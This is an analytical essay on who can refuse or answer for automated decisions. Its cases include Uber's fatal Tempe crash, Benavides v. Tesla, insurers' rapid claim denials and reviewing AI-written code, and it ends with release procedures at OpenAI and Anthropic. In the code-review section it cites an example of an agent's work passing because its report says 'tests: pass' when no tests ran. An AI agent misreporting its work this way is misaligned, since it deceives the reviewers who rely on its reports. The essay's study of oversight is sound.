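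The NTSB does not identify who approved the cut or the braking design. It reports that the head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management. If that person approved the cut, they had the authority to refuse it, time to think, and evidence that drivers needed watching. Their position would have been similar to that of the head of fraud operations at the painter's bank.

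If we work backward from the harm to find the accountable person, we stop at Vasquez, because she could take control at any moment by braking or turning the wheel. The Board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. Porter and colleagues' objection to takeovers in under ten seconds is fair when a car suddenly hands control to a passenger, but less fair when the driver's whole job is to watch the road.

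Naming Vasquez as the accountable person does not excuse anyone who made earlier decisions that contributed to the death. If Volvo's simulations are right, she and the person who switched off Volvo's automatic braking each have a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, because either of them alone could have prevented the death.

### The probable cause and the prosecution

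The Board determined that the "probable cause" of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Two other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

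This ranking fits poorly with the Board's own analysis. Of its 19 findings, 11 concern Uber's design or management and only two concern the driver's attention. Anyone who read only the probable cause would miss most of what the investigators had learned. Leveson's warning about root causes applies here, because the Board ranked the human act closest to the crash first. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, gave a more balanced account in a separate statement. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and attributed complacency both to the driver and to Uber, which had removed the second operator because the tests were going well.

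Prosecutors distinguished more sharply between the driver and the company. Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. In a letter to them of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), said her office had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as quoted by the law firm Jones Day (2019). Her office gave no reasons. The NTSB adopted its report eight months later, so Polk decided without its final findings on Uber's management.

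Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023), and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The endangerment offence was a felony that a court could later reduce to a misdemeanour. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The company therefore accepted some of the cost, but no court examined whether its managers should have run the tests differently.

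### Was she a moral crumple zone?

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. She had a clear view of a lit road, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading gauge. She also knew that Uber banned phones. According to her phone records, she started the show before the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't just drift after a long, boring shift.

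But research cited by the Board shows that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and get worse as the systems become more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber could not have known which driver would stop watching or when, but it had good reason to expect that one of them would. Thompson's rule about ignorance fits Uber's managers well, since they should have known that a mistake of this kind was probable.

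Vasquez deserved a share of the blame, but she was the only person prosecuted for a death that several people at Uber could also have prevented. Her conviction drew attention away from their decisions. A driver who had been daydreaming instead of using a phone would have been a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also let any employee in the self-driving unit request a suspension of testing over safety concerns. An employee who can only request a suspension still depends on a manager to grant it, but such a procedure at least creates a record of who received the warning and what they did about it.

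### Dividing the fault: *Benavides v. Tesla*

An American jury later had to divide fault between a distracted driver and the company that made his car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was severely injured.

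In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* puts the award against Tesla at $242.57 million. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant. The remaining $42.57 million was Tesla's 33% share of compensatory damages, which implies a total of $129 million for the victims' losses. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

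The plaintiffs argued that the car had no system to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, no camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and no automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. Each corresponds to a decision that somebody at Tesla could have refused to approve. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary of the case, adds that the system had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians. As in Tempe, the car detected the danger but did not stop.

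The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups make the best argument for Tesla in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could have caused false alarms and further collisions. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off. It makes the missing braking feature harder to criticise, but it is a weaker defence on driver monitoring, because a camera that watches the driver does not make the car brake for obstacles that aren't there.

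Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury should not have punished Tesla after finding the driver primarily responsible. But a person's share of the fault does not determine how serious their conduct was. Somebody who caused a third of a harm through recklessness may deserve more punishment than somebody who caused two thirds of it through a moment's carelessness. The business groups also argue that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to punish, because the car complied with industry standards.

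Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She rejected Tesla's arguments, including a complaint that statements about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk, were mentioned at the trial. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

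The jury avoided the all-or-nothing result of the Tempe prosecution by dividing the fault, though the comparison is imperfect because that case was criminal and this one was civil. But the jury could hold Tesla responsible for the car's design without finding out who at the company had approved it or whether anyone had objected.

### When nobody is in the driver's seat

Unlike the cars in the Vasquez and McGee cases, a driverless taxi has no one behind the wheel. Its passenger cannot be expected to stop it from breaking a traffic law, so the search for someone who could have refused has to begin at the company. The people there who could refuse include those who decide which roads the cars may use and which software they run, and any staff who can stop a car remotely.

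In March 2018, less than three weeks before Herzberg's death, Arizona began requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement. The statement had to confirm, among other things, that a car could bring itself to a reasonably safe state if its system failed. The state had no process for checking these statements. Companies that kept a person in the car didn't have to submit one, so Uber never did. In effect, Arizona relied on safety drivers like Vasquez instead of asking Uber how it would keep them attentive.

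Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, under Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permits. An ordinary traffic ticket goes to the driver, who could have driven differently, while this notice goes to a company that can change how every car in its fleet behaves.

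The state can also refuse on the public's behalf. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. In Arizona, the governor suspended Uber's tests only after the fatal crash.

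Waymo's nationwide pause shows that people at the company had the authority and the means to stop freeway rides. An investigator would want to know who had approved those rides and what that person knew about how the cars handled road closures. Neither a notice of noncompliance nor the freeway ban requires Waymo to disclose either. The duty has moved from a driver to a company, where the problem of many hands again makes it hard to identify the person responsible.

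### Whom do people blame?

Elish feared that blame would fall on the nearest human operator. Psychologists have tested how ordinary people divide blame between humans and AI, and their results only partly support her fear. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with people in Britain and the United States. The first had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants read an invented story in which a human and an AI both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how much the human and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

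The first three studies varied who chose the goal and who chose to hack. The table gives the average ratings for causing the losses in the second and third studies.

| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The human asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells the human to hack accounts | 84 | 56 |
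| The AI asks for money, and the human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 |

In the first story, the AI carried out the hacking, but participants held the more distant human more responsible. When the AI chose the harmful method itself, they held the AI more responsible, even though a human had started it. Participants seem to have looked for whoever freely chose the wrongdoing, not just whoever was closest to the harm. They were also harder on humans than on AI systems for the same act. A human who chose to hack scored 93, while an AI that made the same choice scored 80.

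The fourth study is more relevant to Uber because it added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer had skipped safety tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants gave the developer an average of 82 and the AI 73, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding the developer hardly changed ratings of the AI but significantly lowered ratings of the user. People who hear only about Vasquez's phone may therefore judge her more harshly than people who also hear about the disabled brakes and the missing second operator.

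The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the human had only asked for money, the human's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the human's conduct was the same. Describing a system as several parts can apparently make its user look less responsible.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found less difference in how people blame humans and machines. Across three studies, 628 participants read about accidents in driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine had acted independently. They blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Carro and Lagnado's participants may have treated humans more harshly because one party in their stories gave the other instructions, and people may assume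 that a human is freer than a machine to disobey.

Neither set of experiments included a safety driver who failed to step in. The stories about hacking also involve deliberate wrongdoing, whereas Vasquez never meant to hurt anyone. Carro and Lagnado cite two earlier studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system. This is further evidence against a general bias towards blaming the nearest human.

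People who tend to blame whoever broke a norm could still create a moral crumple zone if the clearest norms apply to the person nearest the harm. Vasquez broke Uber's ban on phones and an Arizona law against watching a screen while driving. Uber broke no federal safety standard when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking, and Arizona did not require a second operator.

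## Approvals given in seconds: insurance claims and AI-written code

Rafaela Vasquez had one road to watch, and an attentive driver would have had time to brake. But other people who check automated decisions are given far more than they can read. In 2023, for example, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

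### Cigna's denials

Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), checks each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it. According to former employees, claims that don't match go to a medical director, a Cigna doctor who rejects them in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

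Nick van Terheyden, a doctor himself, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. His physician had suspected a vitamin D deficiency and the test confirmed it, but Cigna's letter said the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

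The medical director who signed his letter rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked on nothing else for eight hours a day over 40 days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. She had no real power to refuse a particular denial on its merits because she had neither the time nor the file.

She could still have refused to sign. A doctor who signs a medical judgement without opening the file knows that she has not made one. In Thompson's terms, her ignorance about van Terheyden was not innocent. How much she is to blame depends partly on what would have happened to her if she had refused. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases, so a doctor who stopped to read the files would have stood out.

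The people who developed and approved the system had more time. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, developed it with his team more than a decade before the report. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to contest them, because processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. A former official who helped conceive the system said colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it.

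In 2014, officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. An internal presentation estimated that Cigna would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. The presentation also acknowledged that the denials would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Whoever approved the change had these estimates and could have kept all of those claims out of the medical directors' queues by refusing.

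Muney defends the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. He says reviewing each one by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes Cigna calling the article "misleading and inflammatory" in court. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That label makes little difference to accountability, which depends on whether a doctor examined the claim.

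Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He let some patients continue with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of a health plan's members. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he did so because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

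The case was still at an early stage in August 2026. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one plaintiff, leaving two. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 24 August, the remaining plaintiffs and Cigna asked for more time to gather evidence. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns predictions made by nH Predict, a tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about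 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not decide claims. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the company describes it as a tool to support care and says that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. If so, those physicians had authority over those decisions, and an investigator would want to know how freely they could disagree with the tool's estimate.

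Potter, a critic of the insurers, cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff had more room for exceptions, but they would have had to offset each extra day with a shorter stay for somebody else.

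The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which is little evidence about the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower. The low appeal rate is still worrying, because an appeal may be a patient's only chance to have somebody look at the case properly. Cigna similarly estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

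The court dismissed some of the legal claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether the company kept a promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could show who had the power to refuse. The documents include performance reviews and pay data for medical directors and care coordinators, which could reveal whether disagreeing with the tool hurt anyone's career. UnitedHealth must also name the members of its internal AI review board and the staff who took part in denying coverage to 300 patients. The judge cited a Senate subcommittee's finding that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it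 began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That finding alone does not show that the tool caused the increase, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) also says that one measure of damages is the extra premium customers paid for a review process they did not get. On that measure, customers could have suffered a loss even if UnitedHealth never denied them anything, and the decision that matters becomes the one to adopt nH Predict. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue that the company raised this defence too late.

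The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to sue on behalf of all affected customers. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began.

### The responsibility vacuum

Software companies face a similar problem when AI agents write code. An agent proposes a change to a program, automated checks test it, and a human reviewer approves it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that if agents produce changes fast enough, nobody can be responsible for approving them.

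They define authority as the formal right to trigger a decision, whether or not the holder understands it. Someone has capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what the decision involves and how it could go wrong, well enough to take responsibility for it. This depends on time, attention and access to the original material, such as the code itself. If D is a decision and E is any person or body, the definition of a responsibility vacuum is:

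Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

This definition covers decisions that took effect when nobody had both authority and capacity. Cigna's claim denials would fit it if, as the former employees say, the medical directors had the authority to deny claims but never saw the files.

The model compares G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, with H, the number a reviewer can properly examine in that time. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 400 code changes in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a real review takes ten minutes, H is 48 a day, and G is more than eight times H. The reviewer can examine 48 changes and approve the other 352 without review, or glance at all 400.

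Romanchuk and Bondar think that once G exceeds some multiple of H, which they call τ (tau), the reviewer no longer has time to understand the changes and relies on whether the automated checks passed. They call this ritual review. It looks the same as careful review in an ordinary approval log, which is why Cigna's internal figures on speed were such useful evidence.

The paper also argues that adding automated checks makes the vacuum worse, because reviewers who see more passed checks read less code. These checks can confirm that a program builds and passes its existing tests, but not that the tests are sufficient or that the change does what anybody wanted. Some checks may also verify nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a program accepts an agent's work if the agent's report contains the words "tests: pass", even if nobody ran any tests.

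This part of the argument is too strong. A good automated check catches faults the reviewer would otherwise have to look for, which could raise H. Romanchuk and Bondar measure nothing, so they cannot show whether this outweighs the temptation to read less. They write that their conclusion follows from their assumptions and "does not require empirical validation". The logic is fair, since people cannot understand what they have no time to read. But only data could show how many companies are in this position or how large τ is.

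The sudden collapse of review is also an assumption. A reviewer with 400 changes and an average of 72 seconds for each could spend 30 seconds on each of 370 trivial ones and almost ten minutes on each of the other 30. But the reviewer has to sort the changes before understanding them, and a harmful one may look trivial.

A more important limitation is that the model considers each approval separately. Even if nobody could have made an informed decision about the 317th change of the day, somebody decided how many agents to run and how many reviewers to hire, and that person could have worked out by simple division that the reviewer could not read everything. The vacuum in the individual approvals may therefore have a clear cause in an earlier decision by someone who had the power to refuse. Romanchuk and Bondar leave room for this, because their model assumes that nobody has been put in charge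 of a whole batch of changes.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, they each completed per month. By April 2026, developers were submitting an average of 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

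The number of people reviewing code also grew, but only by half, while the total number of changes roughly tripled. The company covered much of the difference with AI reviewers.

| Type of review | Share of changes before | Share of changes after |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
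| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

More changes received a human comment than before, even though the percentage fell, because the total tripled. For every 100 changes the company used to handle, it now handled about 310. Roughly 65 of those received a human comment, up from 39, but about 99 received no human review, up from 11.

The pattern for individual reviewers fits a limited H. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A lack of time alone probably doesn't explain this, because a person could comment on well over three changes a month. Reviewers were also developers, and the company's target was based on how many changes they completed, not how carefully they read other people's. Some silent approvals may have followed careful reading, so a missing comment does not prove that a review was a ritual.

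One result does not fit the model. Where people still reviewed AI-written code, they did not simply approve it without scrutiny. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion.

The share of code changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reversals also depend on somebody noticing the problem, and fewer people were now reading the code.

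These results weaken the idea that a responsibility vacuum quickly leads to disaster. They do not refute the claim about responsibility, because code can work well even if nobody understood it when they approved it. The results also come from a favourable setting, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so a company with older software might see different results.

If one of the unread changes caused serious harm, an investigator would trace it back to the people who set the conditions for review. The chief technology officer set a target for output and presumably could have set one for review. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Those changes may have no human approver to question, so the investigator would ask whoever introduced the automatic approvals what they knew about the AI reviewer's mistakes.

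### Defending the machine's decision

Some workers have to answer for an AI system's decisions without having approved them even as a formality. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (*From Tool to Agent*, 2026) interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six were doctors, five worked in finance, and five used systems that scheduled shifts, recommended job candidates or allocated resources.

The doctors kept the final say, and overruling the AI was an ordinary part of their job. The finance workers couldn't overrule the software that approved or refused each loan, but they had to explain the result to the customer. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record".

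The software often gave these workers little explanation to pass on to customers. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. All he could say was that he was sorry and didn't know why. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the software had left out something important, but they had little opportunity to add the information or change the result.

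Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a worker remains accountable for an outcome after authority over it has moved to an AI system. A banker who doesn't know why the software refused a loan, for example, can hear the customer's complaint but can't give a real explanation. Nissenbaum's view that people can answer for things they did not cause therefore doesn't seem enough to justify the arrangement.

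Workers in the third group could sometimes depart from the system's recommendation, but they had to justify doing so, while agreeing required no explanation. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". If the code reviewer with 400 changes a day had to spend five minutes justifying each rejection, twenty rejections would take up more than a fifth of an eight-hour day, leaving even less time to read the other changes.

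Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these arrangements are. The roles also overlap with the sectors, so some of the differences may come from medicine or banking rather than from the position of the AI. Lee and colleagues did not interview the managers who chose the systems, the next people in the chain to question.

### Restoring the power to refuse

Management experts often recommend naming a responsible person. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a panel that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group surveyed in September 2026. Of the 29 experts who responded, 72% agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The organisers' recommendations included "Name a human accountable for every decision". The experts did not vote on that advice, so the 72% does not measure support for it.

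Van Terheyden's denial letter already carried a doctor's name. Naming someone for every decision does not give that person time to make it, and a reviewer named on 400 decisions a day could become the moral crumple zone for all of them. The organisers also advised companies to "Govern the system, not the agent", which extends responsibility to those who build and deploy the system. That advice is closer to what the reviewers need, because someone has to change their working conditions.

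The most direct remedy is to limit volume. With a cap of 48 changes a day, the code reviewer could understand each one, but the company would have to hire eight more reviewers or give up most of the output. Cigna would need far more reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of 300,000 denials would take 50,000 hours, the equivalent of more than 150 doctors working full time for two months.

Cigna might not have hired them. By its own estimate, adding the nerve test to the list saved about $135 per denied claim, while processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. If forced to review each claim properly, the company would probably have gone back to paying. A limit can therefore protect people by making careless refusals unprofitable, even if it doesn't lead to more reviews. But insurers would also pay for tests that patients didn't need, and customers would bear some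 of that cost.

Another option is to ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. A medical director could spend two weeks deciding whether the nerve test belonged on the list, and then answer for that rule, instead of signing 17,800 denials a year. The director would have time to think, and the decision would be important enough to justify a refusal. The rule would not help a patient with unusual circumstances, so the company would still need a doctor with time to consider exceptions. This approach might also break the law in states that require a doctor to review each claim.

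Making each decision larger helps only if the reviewer then has to answer a different question. Combining 30 code changes into one would reduce the number of approvals but not the amount of code to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical change had already grown from 35 lines to 61.

Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making one person responsible for a whole batch or system, and this owner could review a sample instead of everything. Suppose that 8 of the 400 daily changes contain a serious fault, and that the owner properly reviews 48 chosen at random. If they recognise every fault in the sample, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one on the first day, and about 95% within three days. They would soon know that the system was producing faults and could stop it, if they had the power to do so. Without that power, they would only be another person to blame.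 Each faulty change would still have an 88% chance of going unreviewed on the day it appeared, so the owner could answer for the system's performance but usually not for a particular change.

Companies could also let reviewers refuse without justifying it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already makes stopping the default when staff cannot show that an alarm is false. An insurer could apply the same idea by paying any claim that its doctor declined to deny. It would also have to stop ranking doctors by speed, since a right to refuse has little effect if using it leads to a bad performance review.

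This causes problems when people depend on one another's work. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that ignoring the AI system "breaks everything for everyone else". Refusals without reasons also make it harder to correct the system. A company could reduce both problems by letting refusals take effect immediately and later asking for a short explanation in a sample of cases. But someone with 1.2 seconds per claim would have no time to find a reason to refuse, so the right to refuse needs to come with a limit on the number of cases each person reviews.

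Romanchuk and Bondar's remaining option is to give the automated system authority openly and hold the organisation liable for what it does. This would at least end the pretence that a person had checked each decision. In the more limited version that He and colleagues recommend, a company decides in advance which changes may go ahead without human review and monitors which code people no longer read. Whoever approved that policy would have had time to consider it and the authority to reject it, so an investigator would have someone to question about a change that no human had seen.

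## Who can stop a model's release at AI companies

A large AI developer makes only a few release decisions a year and can spend weeks on each, so time is less of a problem than when an insurance claim is denied in 1.2 seconds. It is harder to tell whether anyone who thinks a model is unsafe has the authority to stop its release, and whether they would be overruled.

### Charts and standards for assigning roles

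Many organisations assign roles with a RACI chart. For each task, the chart lists who is responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result and usually approves it), consulted (gives an opinion beforehand) and informed (hears about it afterwards). The usual advice is to name only one accountable person per task. At the painter's bank, the analyst would be responsible for testing the agent, and the head of fraud operations would be accountable for letting it close accounts. The bank's lawyers might be consulted and the reviewers informed.

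The painter could use the RACI chart to find out whom to ask for, but the chart has no column for the authority to say no, or for the time and knowledge needed to use it. It would look the same if the director had told the head of fraud operations that the agent would start in April regardless of what she signed. The lawyers could object and be overruled. RAPID, a similar scheme from the consultancy Bain & Company, includes people who must agree before a recommendation can go forward, which is closer to a power to refuse.

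Apple popularised a simpler practice, naming one "directly responsible individual" for each task. This helps with the problem of many hands, because nobody can assume that a colleague is handling the task. However, managers will normally judge that individual by whether the task gets done. Someone directly responsible for launching a model on 1 March has a strong reason to launch it and may have no authority to cancel the launch.

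The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, in January 2023. NIST recommends that organisations document who manages which risks, make executives responsible for decisions about those risks, decide whether development or deployment should proceed, and assign someone to shut down a system that performs badly. The guide covers more of the power to refuse than a RACI chart does, but a company could follow it and still let an executive override every warning from the people who ran the tests.

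Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard requires top management to assign authority as well as responsibility, and its controls include a way to report concerns. An auditor can check that the roles exist and that staff know about them, but a certificate doesn't show whether anyone in those roles has ever said no, or what happened to them if they did.

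OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites both documents as influences. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework assigns responsibility to two companies in the OpenAI group, one American and one Irish. It refers readers to an appendix in an older document for the people who decide on releases.

### OpenAI's procedure

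Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers models that might enable severe harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. Employees test a model and report the results. If the model has reached a capability level OpenAI calls High, they also report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reads the reports and can recommend a release, ask for more evidence or ask for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.

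OpenAI's advisory group is informed but has no authority to block a release. OpenAI says its leaders can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The worry behind this rule is reasonable, since advisers could otherwise block a release without giving a reason by never finishing their review. A deadline for the review would also prevent this, and leaders would still have to hear the advice.

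The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's members to one-year terms, along with the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A member who objected to several releases might not be reappointed. The group does have the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, so it can require a review but can't dictate the outcome.

OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them. OpenAI also said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But version 2 of the framework doesn't require the chief executive to wait for the committee, so the committee could delay a disputed release only if its members learned of it in time.

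OpenAI's board has failed before to enforce a decision it had the formal power to make. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Delaying one model would be a much smaller decision and probably easier to sustain, but directors considering it would know that the dismissal was reversed.

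OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but in practice the chief executive decides whether to accept that risk. The framework also requires OpenAI to document why it found the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. This requirement is more useful to an investigator, because after a harm the record would help show what the person who approved the release knew.

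All of this depends on competent testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives the decision about releasing a model to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy. The company's experts first assess its models and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officials then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. Afterwards they send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

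The officer has more authority than OpenAI's advisers because the officer's approval is part of the decision. Presumably either person could stop a release by withholding approval, but the policy has no rule for disagreements between them. It also does not specify who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can, he could replace an officer who refused approval with one who would give it.

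A model might also be released between Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each model. In the meantime, the officer approves "relevant" decisions on development and deployment, and the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. An investigator tracing harm from one model would therefore need the record of the officer's approval as well as the latest Risk Report.

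Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its managers and investors, and they own no shares in the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trust controls the board and that going public would put increasing pressure on this arrangement. The company has since gone public. Control of the board gives the trustees long-term influence over the chief executive, but it is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

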